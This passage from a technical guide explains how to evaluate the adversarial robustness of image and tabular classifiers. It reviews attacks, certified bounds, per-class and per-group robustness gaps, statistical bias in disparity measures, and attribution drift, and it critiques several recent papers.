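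The leader on CIFAR-10 is therefore the unmodified network, a very large model from 2024 with 93.68% accuracy without attack and 73.71% under attack. The ImageNet leader reaches 59.68% accuracy under attack at half the budget. Both results may be out of date. In August 2025, Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, listed the repository's latest change as 31 March 2025, and Bunzel's catalogue of July 2026 has no CIFAR-10 model later than 2024.

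### One classifier, two opposite verdicts

Most of this research concerns pictures and neural networks. Many security products instead classify tables of numbers, such as the length of a web address or the size of a data packet, and use models built from decision trees. Rajhans and Khawarey (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, tested such models on four data sets:

- Phishing URL, with 10,000 web addresses and 48 features;
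- UNSW-NB15, with 82,332 records of network traffic and 43 features;
- NF-ToN-IoT, from which they sampled 40,000 records of traffic between connected devices, with 10 features;
- HIKARI-2021, from which they sampled 20,000 records of encrypted traffic, with 83 features.

They trained random forests and XGBoost models on each data set, and a small neural network on the first two. A random forest averages the answers of many trees, while XGBoost adds up the answers of many small trees, each correcting the errors of those before it.

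Two white-box attacks, the single-step FGSM and the iterative PGD, targeted the neural network. Three black-box attacks targeted the tree models, which have no usable gradients. ZOO estimates gradients by slightly changing one feature at a time and measuring how the model's scores change. Square Attack makes random changes and keeps those that increase the model's error. HopSkipJump uses only the predicted class and searches along the boundary between classes. The largest attack budget allowed each feature to change by up to 0.30 standard deviations.

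Rajhans and Khawarey summarise each accuracy curve in a robustness index, its average height:

RI = (1/ε_max) ∫₀^ε_max Acc(ε) dε

Acc(ε) is accuracy under attack at budget ε, and ε_max is the largest budget tested. Joining the four points of the hypothetical road-sign curve with straight lines gives an index of 0.79, well above the 62% accuracy at ε_max. Because the index includes small budgets, it makes a model look more robust than it is at large ones, so a report should also print the curve.

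| Data set | Model | Accuracy without attack | RI, ZOO | RI, Square | RI, HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing URL | Random forest | 0.977 | 0.915 | 0.793 | 0.805 |
| Phishing URL | XGBoost | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.362 | 0.653 |
| UNSW-NB15 | Random forest | 0.964 | 0.806 | 0.184 | 0.844 |
| UNSW-NB15 | XGBoost | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.299 | 0.806 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.679 | 0.482 | 0.517 |
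| NF-ToN-IoT | XGBoost | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.460 | 0.516 |
| HIKARI-2021 | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.654 | 0.492 | 0.619 |
| HIKARI-2021 | XGBoost | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.438 | 0.894 |

On the phishing data, ZOO makes XGBoost look almost invulnerable, with an index of 0.980. Square Attack brings the same model down to 0.362.

This happens because a tree model's score changes in steps. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether an address has more than 60 characters. Lengths of 45 and 46 get the same answer, so the score doesn't change. The sum of a few hundred trees also has flat steps. ZOO's tiny changes almost always stay on one step, so its estimated slope is zero and the direction it picks is essentially random. Square Attack makes larger changes and doesn't need a slope. Rajhans and Khawarey attribute ZOO's better results against random forests to averaging, which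 makes the score change more smoothly.

Running ZOO for 200 steps instead of 20 did not improve its result on the phishing data, where XGBoost's index stayed the same. ZOO had also used more queries than Square Attack in the main test, about 980 per example at each budget compared with 150. Across five repetitions with different random seeds, the average gap between the two attacks was between 0.53 and 0.58 on every data set, so the result does not depend on a single seed.

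HopSkipJump would not have been a safe choice either. On UNSW-NB15, the random forest's index was 0.844 under HopSkipJump and 0.184 under Square Attack. But Square Attack was the weakest of the four attacks on the face classifier, so a report that names only one attack deserves suspicion, whichever attack it is.

On the phishing data, the neural network showed one of the warning signs. Its index was 0.725 under iterative PGD and 0.610 under single-step FGSM, although PGD should be the stronger attack and give the lower index. PGD's settings were at fault, because ten steps of 0.01 could move a feature by at most 0.10, a third of the largest budget. Rajhans and Khawarey attribute the problem to small budgets, but they also mistakenly write that ten such steps reach 0.30. Their experiment with larger steps on UNSW-NB15 supports the simpler explanation that the steps were too small. With steps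 of 0.05, PGD lowered the index to 0.679, below the 0.713 under FGSM in the same experiment.

The exact values are less certain than the gap between attacks. The researchers used only 300 test examples for most black-box attacks and 120 for HopSkipJump, and stronger attacks might lower the figures further. Real attackers may have fewer options and lower the figures less, because the researchers changed each feature independently, which can produce traffic records that no real connection could generate. The study also found that changes too weak to alter an answer could shift its attributions.

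Retraining XGBoost with examples from Square Attack raised its index on the phishing data from 0.372 to 0.755, with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy. But the test used the same attack as the training, which can overstate the benefit. The results on UNSW-NB15 are smaller but more convincing, because the index rose by 0.075 under Square Attack and by 0.081 under HopSkipJump, which the training didn't use. The random forest on the phishing data got slightly worse.

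### The same attack in different software

Even the right attack can fail if it is poorly implemented. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues) describes AttackBench, a benchmark that compares implementations of gradient-based attacks. It covers 102 attacks on nine neural networks, using CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and gives every attack the same number of queries. For each network, it plots the lowest accuracy that any attack reached at each perturbation budget. An attack's optimality score measures how close its own curve comes to this one, with 100% for a perfect match.

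σ-zero, DDN, PDPGD and APGD (the gradient attack in AutoAttack) consistently came out ahead. They don't all suit the same threat model. For example, σ-zero is designed to change as few input values as possible, so it can't test a limit of 8/255 on every pixel. The score is also relative, and a future attack could beat all 102.

More worryingly, APGD scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in a library called AdvLib but 26% in ART, a widely used toolbox from IBM. Cinà and colleagues say such differences often come from details like the number of restarts or the measure of error the attack tries to increase. A buyer should ask for the library and its version as well as the attack's name.

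Software errors can also exaggerate a weakness. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent* (2025) examines code that attacked pictures in several rounds, with a budget of 8/255. Each round started from the previous round's altered picture instead of the original, so the total change grew to about 16/255 after two rounds and 31/255 after four. Testers can catch this error by measuring how far the finished pictures differ from the originals at most. The RobustBench example with 50 pictures prints this figure as 0.03137, which is 8/255.

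### Auto-ART's claims

Talluri, an independent researcher, has built Auto-ART, a free tool that automates much of this work. It offers more than 50 attacks, checks for gradient masking before the slow tests begin, and measures changes to the input in several ways. One budget might limit the largest change to any pixel, another the sum of all changes, and others rotations or changes of meaning. Using several measures matters because a model trained to resist one kind of change may be weak against another.

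Talluri's abstract reports a gap of 23.5 percentage points between average and worst-case robustness, but the results section gives that gap as 11.2 points. Across ten CIFAR-10 models, accuracy was 12.3 points below the usual per-pixel figure when averaged over the kinds of change, and 23.5 points below it under the most damaging kind. The abstract's figure is therefore the gap between the worst case and the usual per-pixel test.

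Talluri selects the worst kind of change once per model rather than for each picture, so the true worst-case accuracy could be even lower. The result also depends on the chosen budgets, because no limit on the sum of all changes is naturally equivalent to 8/255 per pixel. The direction of the result is still plausible. Talluri cites an earlier benchmark by Dai and colleagues, who tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack and found worst-case accuracy below random guessing.

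The evidence for the tool's quick screening score is weaker. The score is supposed to rank models in nearly the same order as AutoAttack with about a thirtieth of the computation. Talluri reports a Kendall coefficient of 0.82 for the ten models, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. But three of the ten accuracies in the table belong to other models on the RobustBench leaderboard. For instance, Talluri gives the large Pang2022 model 71.07%, which is the score of Peng2023; Croce and colleagues list Pang2022 at 63.35%. The printed figures give a coefficient of 0.87, and the leaderboard's accuracies for the named models give 0.56. The ranking may be fine if Talluri mixed up the names instead of the accuracies, but a reader can't tell which happened.

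The masking detector has a similar problem. Talluri says it finds 92% of cases, which would be 11 of the 12 known examples, but chose the main threshold to reach that rate on the same 12. The main signal is the average size of the gradient, and the detector treats large values as a warning. A model with vanished gradients would score near zero, so the detector would have to rely on its two other signals. Auto-ART may be useful for finding extra failures, since an altered picture that fools the model is evidence whatever tool produced it. A clean result from Auto-ART should not replace the checks above.

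### What a proof adds

Even if every attack tried fails, another might succeed. Certified robustness rules this out for particular pictures by proving mathematically that no change up to a stated size can alter the classifier's answer. One method calculates the range of scores the network could produce across all allowed changes. Another, randomised smoothing, classifies many noisy copies of the input and takes a vote. A larger majority guarantees the result against larger changes, with a small stated chance that the guarantee is wrong.

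Suppose the testers could certify correct answers for 560 of the 800 road signs, or 70%, at a budget of 2/255. Their attacks at that budget left 88% correct. The true figure must then lie between the two:

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under the tested attacks

Neither the proof nor the attacks could settle the remaining 144 pictures. A better proof or better attacks would narrow the gap. The 70% figure is safer for a regulator, although it may be much too pessimistic. Testers can also report certified accuracy for each class.

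*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* describes proofs as preferable where they are available but notes two drawbacks. Developers usually have to design a network with the proof in mind, and in 2019 the best uncertified defences seemed far more robust than anything researchers could certify. A proof also covers only the images tested, so certified accuracy is still only a sample-based estimate of how the classifier will perform on new images, such as the next stop sign a car meets.

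A certificate for small pixel changes doesn't cover stickers, poisoned training data or faulty cropping software. The programs that produce certificates can also contain errors. Talluri reports that He and colleagues found bugs in three established verification programs, so a report that relies on certificates should name the program and version that produced them.

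## Finding which classes and groups of inputs fail

The testers of the invented road-sign classifier already know which of the 800 pictures survived every attack, so they can break the 62% down by class without running the attacks again. They group the pictures by correct class and divide the number that survived in each class by 200, the number of pictures per class. The counts below replace the provisional 80 correct stop signs in the template.

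| Class | Correct without attack, of 200 | Correct under attack, of 200 | Robust accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 192 | 70 | 35% | 64% |
| Yield | 192 | 120 | 60% | 38% |
| Speed limit | 192 | 150 | 75% | 22% |
| No entry | 192 | 156 | 78% | 19% |

Under attack, accuracy is 35% on stop signs and 71% on the other three classes combined. An attacker who wants a car to drive through a junction will alter a stop sign, and good results on speed limit signs do not prevent that. Accuracy without an attack does not reveal this weakness, because it is 96% in every class.

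### Where the wrong answers go

A confusion matrix built from the attacked pictures shows which wrong answers the classifier gave. The row for stop signs looks like this:

| Correct class | Answer: stop | Answer: yield | Answer: speed limit | Answer: no entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 70 | 8 | 104 | 18 |

Of the 130 errors, 104 are "speed limit" and only eight are the less dangerous "yield".

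When several attacks succeed on one picture, they may produce different wrong answers. Before they see the results, testers should choose a rule for which answer to count, such as the one with the highest confidence. They should also show the matrix for unaltered pictures next to this one, since eight of the 130 errors were there before the attack.

The count of 104 is a minimum because the tested attacker accepted any wrong answer, and the attacks produced whichever one was easiest to reach. An attack aimed only at "speed limit" might succeed on more stop signs, and testers should run one if that error is the dangerous one.

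### Evidence that the gaps are systematic

On CIFAR-10, the same classes are weak in model after model. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) compared accuracy by class across six image collections, many network designs and several training settings. CIFAR-10 has the same number of training pictures in every class, so a shortage of examples cannot explain the differences. The pattern of strong and weak classes hardly changed between designs, with a cosine similarity above 0.93, where 1 means an identical pattern.

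Benz and colleagues also tested networks after adversarial training, the usual way to harden a model, which means training it on attacked pictures. One such network classified 48.8% of pictures correctly under attack on average, but its accuracy on the worst class was more than 30 points lower. Cats were the most vulnerable class under attack, while dogs were the most vulnerable under most natural corruptions, such as frost. A developer who tested only with bad weather would therefore have misidentified the class most vulnerable to attack.

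In *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training*, Tian, Kuang and colleagues (2021) found gaps in robustness between classes on all six of their data sets, from 6 percentage points on handwritten digits to about 80 on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 they tried five attacks on four hardened networks, and cats were the weakest class and automobiles the strongest in all 20 combinations. Under the iterative attack PGD, one network classified 71.6% of automobiles and 25.3% of cats correctly.

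A weak attack understates the gap between classes. On the same network, accuracy on cats was 41.5% under the single-step attack FGSM. Switching to PGD lowered accuracy by 16 points on cats and 10 points on automobiles. Tian and colleagues then adjusted PGD to work better on pictures where the classifier is unsure. On another of the networks, this lowered average accuracy from 60.7% to 50.4%, but accuracy on deer fell from 47.9% to 23.0%.

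Their confusion matrices suggest that cats do so badly because they look like other animals, so a small change to the image is enough to change the label. Of 1,000 attacked cat images, the classifier labelled 262 as cats, 254 as dogs, 139 as frogs, 113 as deer, and only 97 as any of the four kinds of vehicle. The matrices are also roughly symmetric, so the classifier often mistakes dogs for cats too.

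Repairing a weak class can weaken others. Tian and colleagues raised robust accuracy on cats from 26.2% to 33.6% by changing how strongly they trained the network to resist attacks on dogs, but robust accuracy on dogs fell from 43.0% to 34.1%. When Benz and colleagues gave weak classes more weight in training, robust accuracy on cats rose by about seven points, but the average across all ten classes fell from 48.8% to 40.2%, so the other nine classes lost about ten points on average. A developer who retrains the road-sign classifier with attacked stop signs therefore needs to recalculate every row of the table.

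Five years later, *FERD* (2025), which proposes another training remedy, still describes large gaps between classes as an inevitable result of raising overall robustness. The gaps also remain when robustness is proven. In *Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, Jin, Huang and colleagues (2025) certified CIFAR-10 pictures one by one with randomised smoothing. They measured changes by their L2 size, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the numbers in a picture. For changes of size up to 0.12, a standard smoothed classifier had a certified accuracy of 71.4% overall and 38% in its worst class.

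Their own training method raised the worst class to 46% without lowering the overall figure. Each class has only 50 test pictures, so this is a rise from 19 pictures to 23. The worst class improved at every setting where any certificate was possible. That is more convincing than the single comparison, although all the settings use the same few pictures.

### GF-Score step by step

Jin and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 picture to certify it. *GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, April 2026) proposes a method that takes much less computation, because it passes each picture through the classifier only once and needs no attack. The paper describes the result as a certified robustness score for every class.

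The calculation starts with a local score for each picture x:

g(x) = √(π/2) × max(p_correct − p_other, 0)

Here p_correct is the classifier's confidence in the correct class and p_other is its highest confidence in any other class. If the invented classifier gives a stop sign 0.55 for "stop" and 0.40 for "speed limit", the local score is 1.253 × (0.55 − 0.40), or about 0.19. A misclassified picture scores 0, and the maximum score is 1.253.

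The score for class k is the mean over its n_k pictures, and the overall score is the weighted average of the class scores:

Ω_k = (1/n_k) Σ g(x), over the pictures in class k

Ω = Σ_k (n_k/N) Ω_k

N is the total number of pictures. Any average splits exactly this way, and Shah and colleagues confirm it with zero numerical error on all 22 models they tested. The road-sign accuracies of 35%, 60%, 75% and 78% average exactly 62%, but we can't tell from this whether the attacks were any good.

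Four measures summarise the differences between classes. The last column shows them calculated from the invented classifier's robust accuracies, since the arithmetic is the same.

| Measure | Calculation | Road-sign classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness Disparity Index | Best class minus worst class | 43 points |
| Normalised Gini coefficient | Average difference between classes, divided by twice the mean | 0.145 |
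| Worst-case class robustness | Score of the worst class | 35% |
| Fairness-penalised score | Mean minus half the disparity index | 40.5% |

Shah and colleagues tested 17 CIFAR-10 models and five ImageNet models from RobustBench. The cat class had the lowest score in 13 of the 17 CIFAR-10 models, and the dog class had the lowest in the other four. They report that, after calibration, the CIFAR-10 scores had a rank correlation of 0.871 with RobustBench's robust accuracies, where 1 would mean the same order.

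### What the score certifies

GF-Score takes its guarantee from *GREAT Score* (Li, Chen and Ho, 2023), which calculates the same local scores on images from a generator, a network that turns random numbers into images. According to its theorem, the mean local score is no larger than the mean L2 change needed to fool the classifier, taken over everything the generator can produce. Even if the theorem is right, it applies only to the average and guarantees nothing for an individual image.

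The proof also has a gap. It relies on a lemma that limits how fast the average margin can change when the generator's random numbers shift, but it applies this limit to a shift in the pixels without showing that the limit holds there.

Li and colleagues also claim that each local score is a certified radius for its own picture, meaning that no smaller change can fool the classifier. Their own results contradict this for the calibrated scores. For the first network in their table, AutoAttack with an L2 budget of 0.5 left 87.2% of 500 generated pictures correct. The true radius of the other 12.8% is then at most 0.5, and no local score can exceed 1.253, so valid radii could average at most

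0.872 × 1.253 + 0.128 × 0.5 = 1.157

The calibrated average is 1.216. The same calculation rules out the calibrated scores of ten of the 17 networks.

Calibration means choosing a temperature, a number that divides the classifier's raw outputs before they become confidences. It raised that network's score from 0.507 to 1.216 without changing any of its decisions, so an attacker would need the same changes as before to fool it. With the common softmax conversion, a low enough temperature pushes the confidence in the chosen class towards 1, and any classifier, defended or not, would then score about 1.253 times its ordinary accuracy.

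A sound theorem about averages could give a guarantee for a single class if it were applied to a generator that produces only that class, such as cats. Shah and colleagues instead argue that each picture has its own lower bound, which carries over to its class, but the theorem does not provide bounds for individual pictures. They also say they used generated pictures, but their uncalibrated scores closely match those that Li and colleagues list for real test pictures. The first network, for example, scores 0.465 in both papers, compared with 0.507 on generated pictures. The theorem doesn't cover real pictures because they don't come from the generator.

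Li and colleagues tuned the temperature using the results of an attack. Shah and colleagues avoid attacks by choosing the temperature at which the ranking of models best matches their accuracy on unattacked inputs. They assume that more robust models are also more accurate, citing the 2019 paper *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, but concede that this may not hold across different architectures. Tuning a robustness score to match ordinary accuracy would hide models that are accurate but fragile, which are the ones a buyer most needs to know about.

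The reported improvement doesn't match the paper's appendix. The uncalibrated scores there give the stated rank correlation of 0.662 with RobustBench, but the calibrated scores give 0.52, so calibration made the ranking worse. The reported 0.871 may be the correlation with ordinary accuracy, which the procedure maximises, but the paper labels it as agreement with RobustBench. The perfect correlation on ImageNet matches the printed scores, but it is based on only five models.

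Shah and colleagues also conclude that more robust models treat classes less equally, because the disparity index rises with the overall score. But the index is a range, and a range tends to grow when all the numbers in it grow. By the Gini coefficient, which adjusts for this, the five highest-scoring CIFAR-10 models treat classes more equally (0.105 to 0.142) than the other twelve (at least 0.177). Choosing by the disparity index would favor Wu2020, which they call the fairest model. Its class scores range from 0.047 to 0.158, all below the 0.335 of the highest-scoring model's worst class.

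Two ImageNet models each have a class that scores 0.000, which the paper presents as zero certified robustness. Since every correct answer adds something to the score, each model must have got nearly all the images in that class wrong, or only barely right, before any attack. This is a serious fault, but an ordinary accuracy test would reveal it.

GF-Score may still be useful for quickly listing the classes where the classifier is unsure, so that testers know where to attack first. Certified results by class should come from counting per-picture certificates, as Jin and colleagues did.

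### How much of a gap is chance

The 35% for stop signs comes from 200 photographs, and another 200 would give a slightly different figure. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 29% to 42%. For yield signs, the next-worst class, it runs from 53% to 67%, so stop signs are clearly weaker. The intervals for speed-limit signs (69% to 80%) and no-entry signs (72% to 83%) overlap so much that the report shouldn't rank these two classes.

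These intervals are valid only if the testers chose the class before seeing the results. Picking the worst class afterwards biases its estimated accuracy downward. Suppose a classifier has ten classes, each with a true robust accuracy of 50%, and the testers use 100 pictures per class. Each result will typically be off by five points, so on average the lowest of the ten will be near 42% and the highest near 58%. The testers would then report a weak class and a gap of about 15 points, even though all ten classes are equally robust.

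The remedy is to split the test pictures in half at random, choose the worst class on one half and measure its accuracy on the other. In the example with ten equal classes, the chosen class would score about 50% on the second half, which is its true accuracy. The interval is wider because the measurement uses only half the pictures. If stop signs scored 35% on their 100 pictures in the second half, the interval would run from 26% to 45%, still well below the 62% average.

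Summary measures of disparity have the same bias. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six of them, including the difference between best and worst group and the Gini-like entropy index, and found that all six exaggerate differences between groups. The error grows as groups get smaller. A spam filter could appear less fair across 40 languages than across 15 age groups simply because each language has fewer e-mails. Their correction subtracts the expected noise from the variance between groups:

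corrected variance = observed variance − average of p_k(1 − p_k)/n_k

Here p_k is the accuracy for group k and n_k is its number of inputs. For the road-sign classifier, the correction lowers the standard deviation between classes only from 19.6 to 19.4 points, so almost all the spread is real. For the ten equal classes, the correction would remove all five points on average.

Bootstrapping, which estimates an interval by redrawing the test data at random, adds sampling noise to data that already contains it. Lum and colleagues simulated a model that was equally accurate on 100 groups of 50 people, so the true variance between groups was zero. In 1,000 runs, ordinary bootstrap intervals for the variance never contained zero, while intervals that corrected for both sources of noise contained it 99.7% of the time. On real census data, a model seemed certain to recognise high earners at different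 rates across racial groups, but after both corrections the difference might be zero.

The finding that cats are the weakest class in CIFAR-10 needs the same caution. Shah and colleagues give an error bound of 0.069 for each class score, so two scores could differ by up to 0.138 through chance alone. The gap between cats and the next-weakest class is smaller than that in all of their models. The bound is conservative, and the attacks by Benz and by Tian also suggest that cats are the weakest class. But all 17 models were tested on the same pictures, so finding cats weakest in 13 of them is much weaker evidence than 13 independent results would be.

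### Groups that are not classes

Failures can also concentrate in certain inputs within a class, which a table by class would not show. When Tian and colleagues replaced the backgrounds of 1,000 cat pictures with plain white, the number classified correctly under attack rose from 262 to 403. Without an attack, the change made little difference (710 correct before and 742 after).

Testers label each input with the condition of interest, then calculate robust accuracy for each group as they do for each class. The condition might be daylight or darkness for road signs, the speaker's dialect for voice commands, and the patient's age or the hospital's scanner for medical scans. Combinations of classes and conditions matter too, but they can leave few inputs to test. If only 20 of the 200 stop signs were photographed at night, one picture would change robust accuracy for night-time stop signs by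 five percentage points.

Li and colleagues scored six online services that guess gender from a face, using 500 generated faces per group. All six scored lower on faces with eyeglasses. The researchers also ran a real attack on one service, which then classified 65.8% of faces with eyeglasses correctly and 89.0% of those without. The score therefore ranked these two groups correctly for that service, regardless of what it certifies. *FIDA* (2026), which attacks face classifiers through a backdoor, reports attack success separately for five racial groups and finds that it varies. Its "Other" group had lower accuracy and mixes many identities, so a tester might find a smaller group within it that fares worse.

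An attack can widen the gap between a model's predictions for different groups of people even if the attacker isn't targeting any group. *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (Rivas and Frank, 2026) trained two models to predict from census records whether someone earns over $50,000. Neither model received the person's sex. The attack could shift six numeric fields, such as age and weekly hours, by up to 0.3 standard deviations. Without an attack, the simpler model predicted a high income for men more often than for women, by 19.0 percentage points. The attack widened this gap to 23.9 points. Adversarial training removed most of the increase but left the original gap almost unchanged, at 18.5 points.

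Rivas and Frank then limited the gap during training, which roughly halved it. But among people who earned over $50,000, the models now correctly identified women more often than men, whereas before they had favoured men. In the simpler model this reversal was small enough to be chance, but in the other it reached 9.8 points under attack. A single fairness figure would not have shown this, so a report on such a classifier should give false positive and false negative rates for each group, with and without attack. It should also give the attack success rate for each group, because a gap in predictions doesn't show whose records are easier to attack. According to *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025), giving an underrepresented group more influence in training to improve fairness can make that group more vulnerable to attack.

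### Searching for failing groups automatically

Testers can only label the conditions they think of, so slice discovery searches for the others. *DEXTER* (2025) defines its goal as finding subgroups on which a model does worse than on the rest of the data. A standard test is Waterbirds, a collection in which some water birds appear against land and some land birds against water. A classifier that relies on the background fails on those birds, and a good search should find them without background labels.

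Early methods searched through existing labels, such as the time or place of a photograph, so they could find only groups that those labels described. According to *BehaviorBox* (2025), later methods use a neural network to turn each input into a list of numbers, so that similar inputs get similar lists, and then look for clusters with many errors. *CASPER* (2026) describes some methods that take these numbers from the classifier itself.

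Newer tools also describe the groups in words. *CB-SLICE* (2026) forms groups only from misclassified images and labels them with concepts. On Waterbirds, it recovered the known failing groups with precision up to about 65 percentage points higher than an older method. However, it works only on networks built to classify through such concepts. *UNBOX* (2026) needs only the classifier's output probabilities, so it suits a buyer who can't see inside the model. Retraining with the groups it found gave 88.6% accuracy on the worst-performing group in Waterbirds.

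These tools look for ordinary errors. To find groups that fail under attack, testers can mark the pictures on which an attack succeeded and search for clusters among the unaltered originals. Clustering the attacked versions is risky because the attack may also cause errors in the network that measures similarity.

Automatic search makes the selection bias worse because it may compare thousands of possible groups instead of ten classes. *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) describes a stricter procedure, in which the researchers fixed the rules that define each group on validation data before they opened the test data, and kept the true group labels sealed until the evaluation was over. One search looked for pictures with little statistical information, but this was a poor guide to errors. The classifiers were 98.8% accurate on the group it selected and 57.3% accurate on their true worst group.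 Testers should therefore report a discovered group as a weakness only after attacking new pictures from it and finding that the classifier fails on them too.

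## Finding which features, regions and concepts fail

In the tests so far, stop signs fail most under attack, and the usual wrong answer is "speed limit". To repair this, a developer needs to know what the attack exploited, which may differ from what the classifier normally relies on. For example, a spam filter might catch a message because it contains the word "prize". The spammer can leave "prize" in place and add twenty words common in office e-mails, such as "meeting" and "invoice". An explanation of the original message would highlight "prize" but not the added words, which were not there yet.

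Testers have to compare the input before and after the attack. They can compare attributions, search for the smallest change that a person can read, or translate the change into concepts.

### Comparing attributions before and after an attack

SHAP, a widely used attribution method, takes the difference between the classifier's score for one input and its average score, and divides that difference among the input's features. A feature's effect can depend on which other features are already included, so SHAP averages the effect over every order in which the features could be added.

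In the example of the invented stop sign with a score of 0.90, the testers treat the picture as two features, the lettering and everything else, and record the score for "stop" with each part covered or visible.

| Visible part | Score before attack | Score after attack |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Lettering only | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Everything except the lettering | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Whole picture | 0.90 | 0.30 |

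Before the attack, the lettering adds 0.30 if it appears first and 0.40 if it appears second, so its SHAP value is the average, 0.35. The rest of the picture adds 0.25 if it appears first and 0.35 if it appears second, which averages 0.30. The two values add up to 0.65, the difference between 0.25 and 0.90. After the attack, the same calculation gives 0.20 for the lettering and −0.15 for the rest.

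The lettering was more important than the rest of the picture before the attack, and it still supported the right answer afterwards. Its value fell by only 0.15, while the value of the rest of the picture fell by 0.45. A developer who had seen only the values from before the attack would have wrongly started the repair with the lettering.

Before their work on tree models, Rajhans and Khawarey (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Adversarial Robustness and Explainability Drift in Cybersecurity Classifiers*, made this comparison for phishing pages and network traffic. They trained a small neural network on each of two data sets, one with 11,000 web addresses and 30 features, the other with 175,000 traffic records and 42 features. They attacked both networks with budgets of up to 0.3 standard deviations per feature. For each feature i, they then calculated the attribution drift on 256 random test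 examples:

Δφᵢ = average of |φᵢ(x′) − φᵢ(x)|

Here φᵢ is the feature's SHAP value, x is the original input and x′ is the attacked input. They also measured sensitivity, which is how steeply the network's error changes with each feature.

On the phishing data, the most sensitive features included the number of dashes in the address and insecure forms on the page. The features that drifted most were those describing redirecting links and resources loaded from other sites. Rajhans and Khawarey conclude that the two rankings overlap, but they name different features for each. They discuss individual features only for the phishing data.

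Some of the drift follows from arithmetic. SHAP values add up to the score minus the average, so an attack that lowers the score by 0.60, as on the stop sign, must produce drifts that total at least 0.60. This helps explain why accuracy and explanations fail together. The useful information is how the drift divides among the features and whether each SHAP value rose or fell, which the absolute values hide. Testers should also report drift separately for successful and failed attacks.

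The study's robustness index, the average height of the accuracy curve, is less reliable than its list of features. For the phishing network, the index was 0.62 under the single-step FGSM and 0.76 under the iterative PGD. PGD was the weaker attack because its steps were too small, as in the later study. After adversarial training, the traffic network had an index of 0.92 under PGD but an accuracy of only 0.73 without an attack. Something went wrong in that test, because an attacker can always leave an input alone, so accuracy under attack should never be higher than accuracy without one. The phishing network's gain under FGSM, from 0.61 to 0.71, is at least possible, although the training used the same attack.

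The attacks also changed every feature freely, which can produce impossible values, such as half a dash in a web address. Before a report lists a feature as a weakness, the testers should check whether an attacker can change it, and by how much.

For pictures, two open-source tools automate much of the comparison. NRTK, the Natural Robustness Toolkit, damages the pictures, and XAITK-Saliency draws heat maps for them. NRTK's worked example uses satellite photographs with classes such as crops, industry and lakes:

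1. Blur the pictures at five strengths, and separately add white specks at five densities of up to 20%.
2. Measure accuracy at each strength and plot the curve.
3. Cover random parts of a picture 200 times and record the classifier's score each time. A region receives a high value if the score tends to be higher when that region is visible. This method is called RISE.
4. Draw one map for the correct class and one for the predicted class, and calculate how much they differ.

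As the blur increased, the maps for the example picture concentrated on green areas and the classifier predicted types of vegetation. At the strongest blur, it predicted "lake". White specks moved the focus from the edges of the picture, which indicated an industrial area, to the centre, and the prediction changed to "residential".

The difference score in step 4 compares the maps for two classes on the same damaged picture, so it is zero whenever the classifier is right. This means the score partly reflects whether the answer was wrong. A better way to see what the damage changed is to compare the map for one class before and after the damage.

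NRTK covers only natural or physical disturbances. Like random noise, these cannot substitute for an attack. But testers can run steps 3 and 4 on attacked images instead of blurred ones. *Cloud-based XAI Services for Assessing Open Repository Models Under Adversarial Attacks* (2024) describes a service that combines adversarial changes with heat maps in this way for publicly available vision models.

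### Searching for the smallest readable change

A typical attack slightly changes thousands of input values, and listing them wouldn't explain the failure. Testers can instead look for a change that alters the classifier's answer and is simple enough to describe in a sentence. Researchers call the resulting input a counterfactual.

Kuriabov, Miller and Li (2026), in *Optimized Instance Alteration for Explaining and Assessing Robustness of Classifiers*, start from an input x₀ and a target class t, and search for the x that minimises

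L(x) = L_class(x) + λ₁ L_sparse(x) + λ₂ ‖x − x₀‖²

The first term is the lead of the strongest other class over t, and it drops to zero once t has caught up. The last term is the squared size of the change. The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the second and third terms count. The middle term is the sparsity penalty:

L_sparse(x) = Σ W_ij · s(|xᵢ − x₀ᵢ|) · s(|xⱼ − x₀ⱼ|), over pairs of different features i and j

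The function s is 0 for an unchanged feature and close to 1 for a clearly changed one. The weight W_ij is small for features that tend to vary together and large for unrelated ones. Suppose the weight is 0.1 for income and credit limit, and 0.9 for income and shoe size. Changing both features in the first pair adds a penalty of about 0.1, while changing both in the second adds about 0.9, so the search is more likely to change the first pair. Changing only one feature adds no penalty under this term, although the last term still limits how far that feature can move.

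For images, the weights between neighbouring pixels are small, which favours compact patches over scattered dots. A second version favours pixels near the edges of objects, where people notice changes most.

In one example, a network gave an insurance customer a 43.0% chance of buying a policy. The method raised this to 50.0%, the point where the prediction flips, by changing three of 85 features. They were relationship status, an insurance attribute and the contribution to a trailer policy. A method based on earlier work by Dandl and colleagues needed eight features. The three changes come from three different groups of related features, so the example demonstrates brevity more than coherence. It is also a favourable case, as the averages for that data set, Coil2000, show:

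| Data set | Features | Changed by the new method | Changed by the Dandl-style method | Changed when only size counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 13 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| Breast Cancer | 30 | 7.5 | 12.0 | 28.2 |
| Digits | 64 | 2.7 | 4.1 | 55.3 |
| Coil2000 | 85 | 13.8 | 24.3 | 80.7 |

The figures are for the version that takes its weights from correlations. Kuriabov and colleagues tested seven data sets, and the Dandl-style method changed fewer features on two small ones, with four and five features. They also report that the new method's changes are more coherent, but they measure coherence with the same weights that the method minimises, so it was likely to score better. The number of changed features is a fairer comparison.

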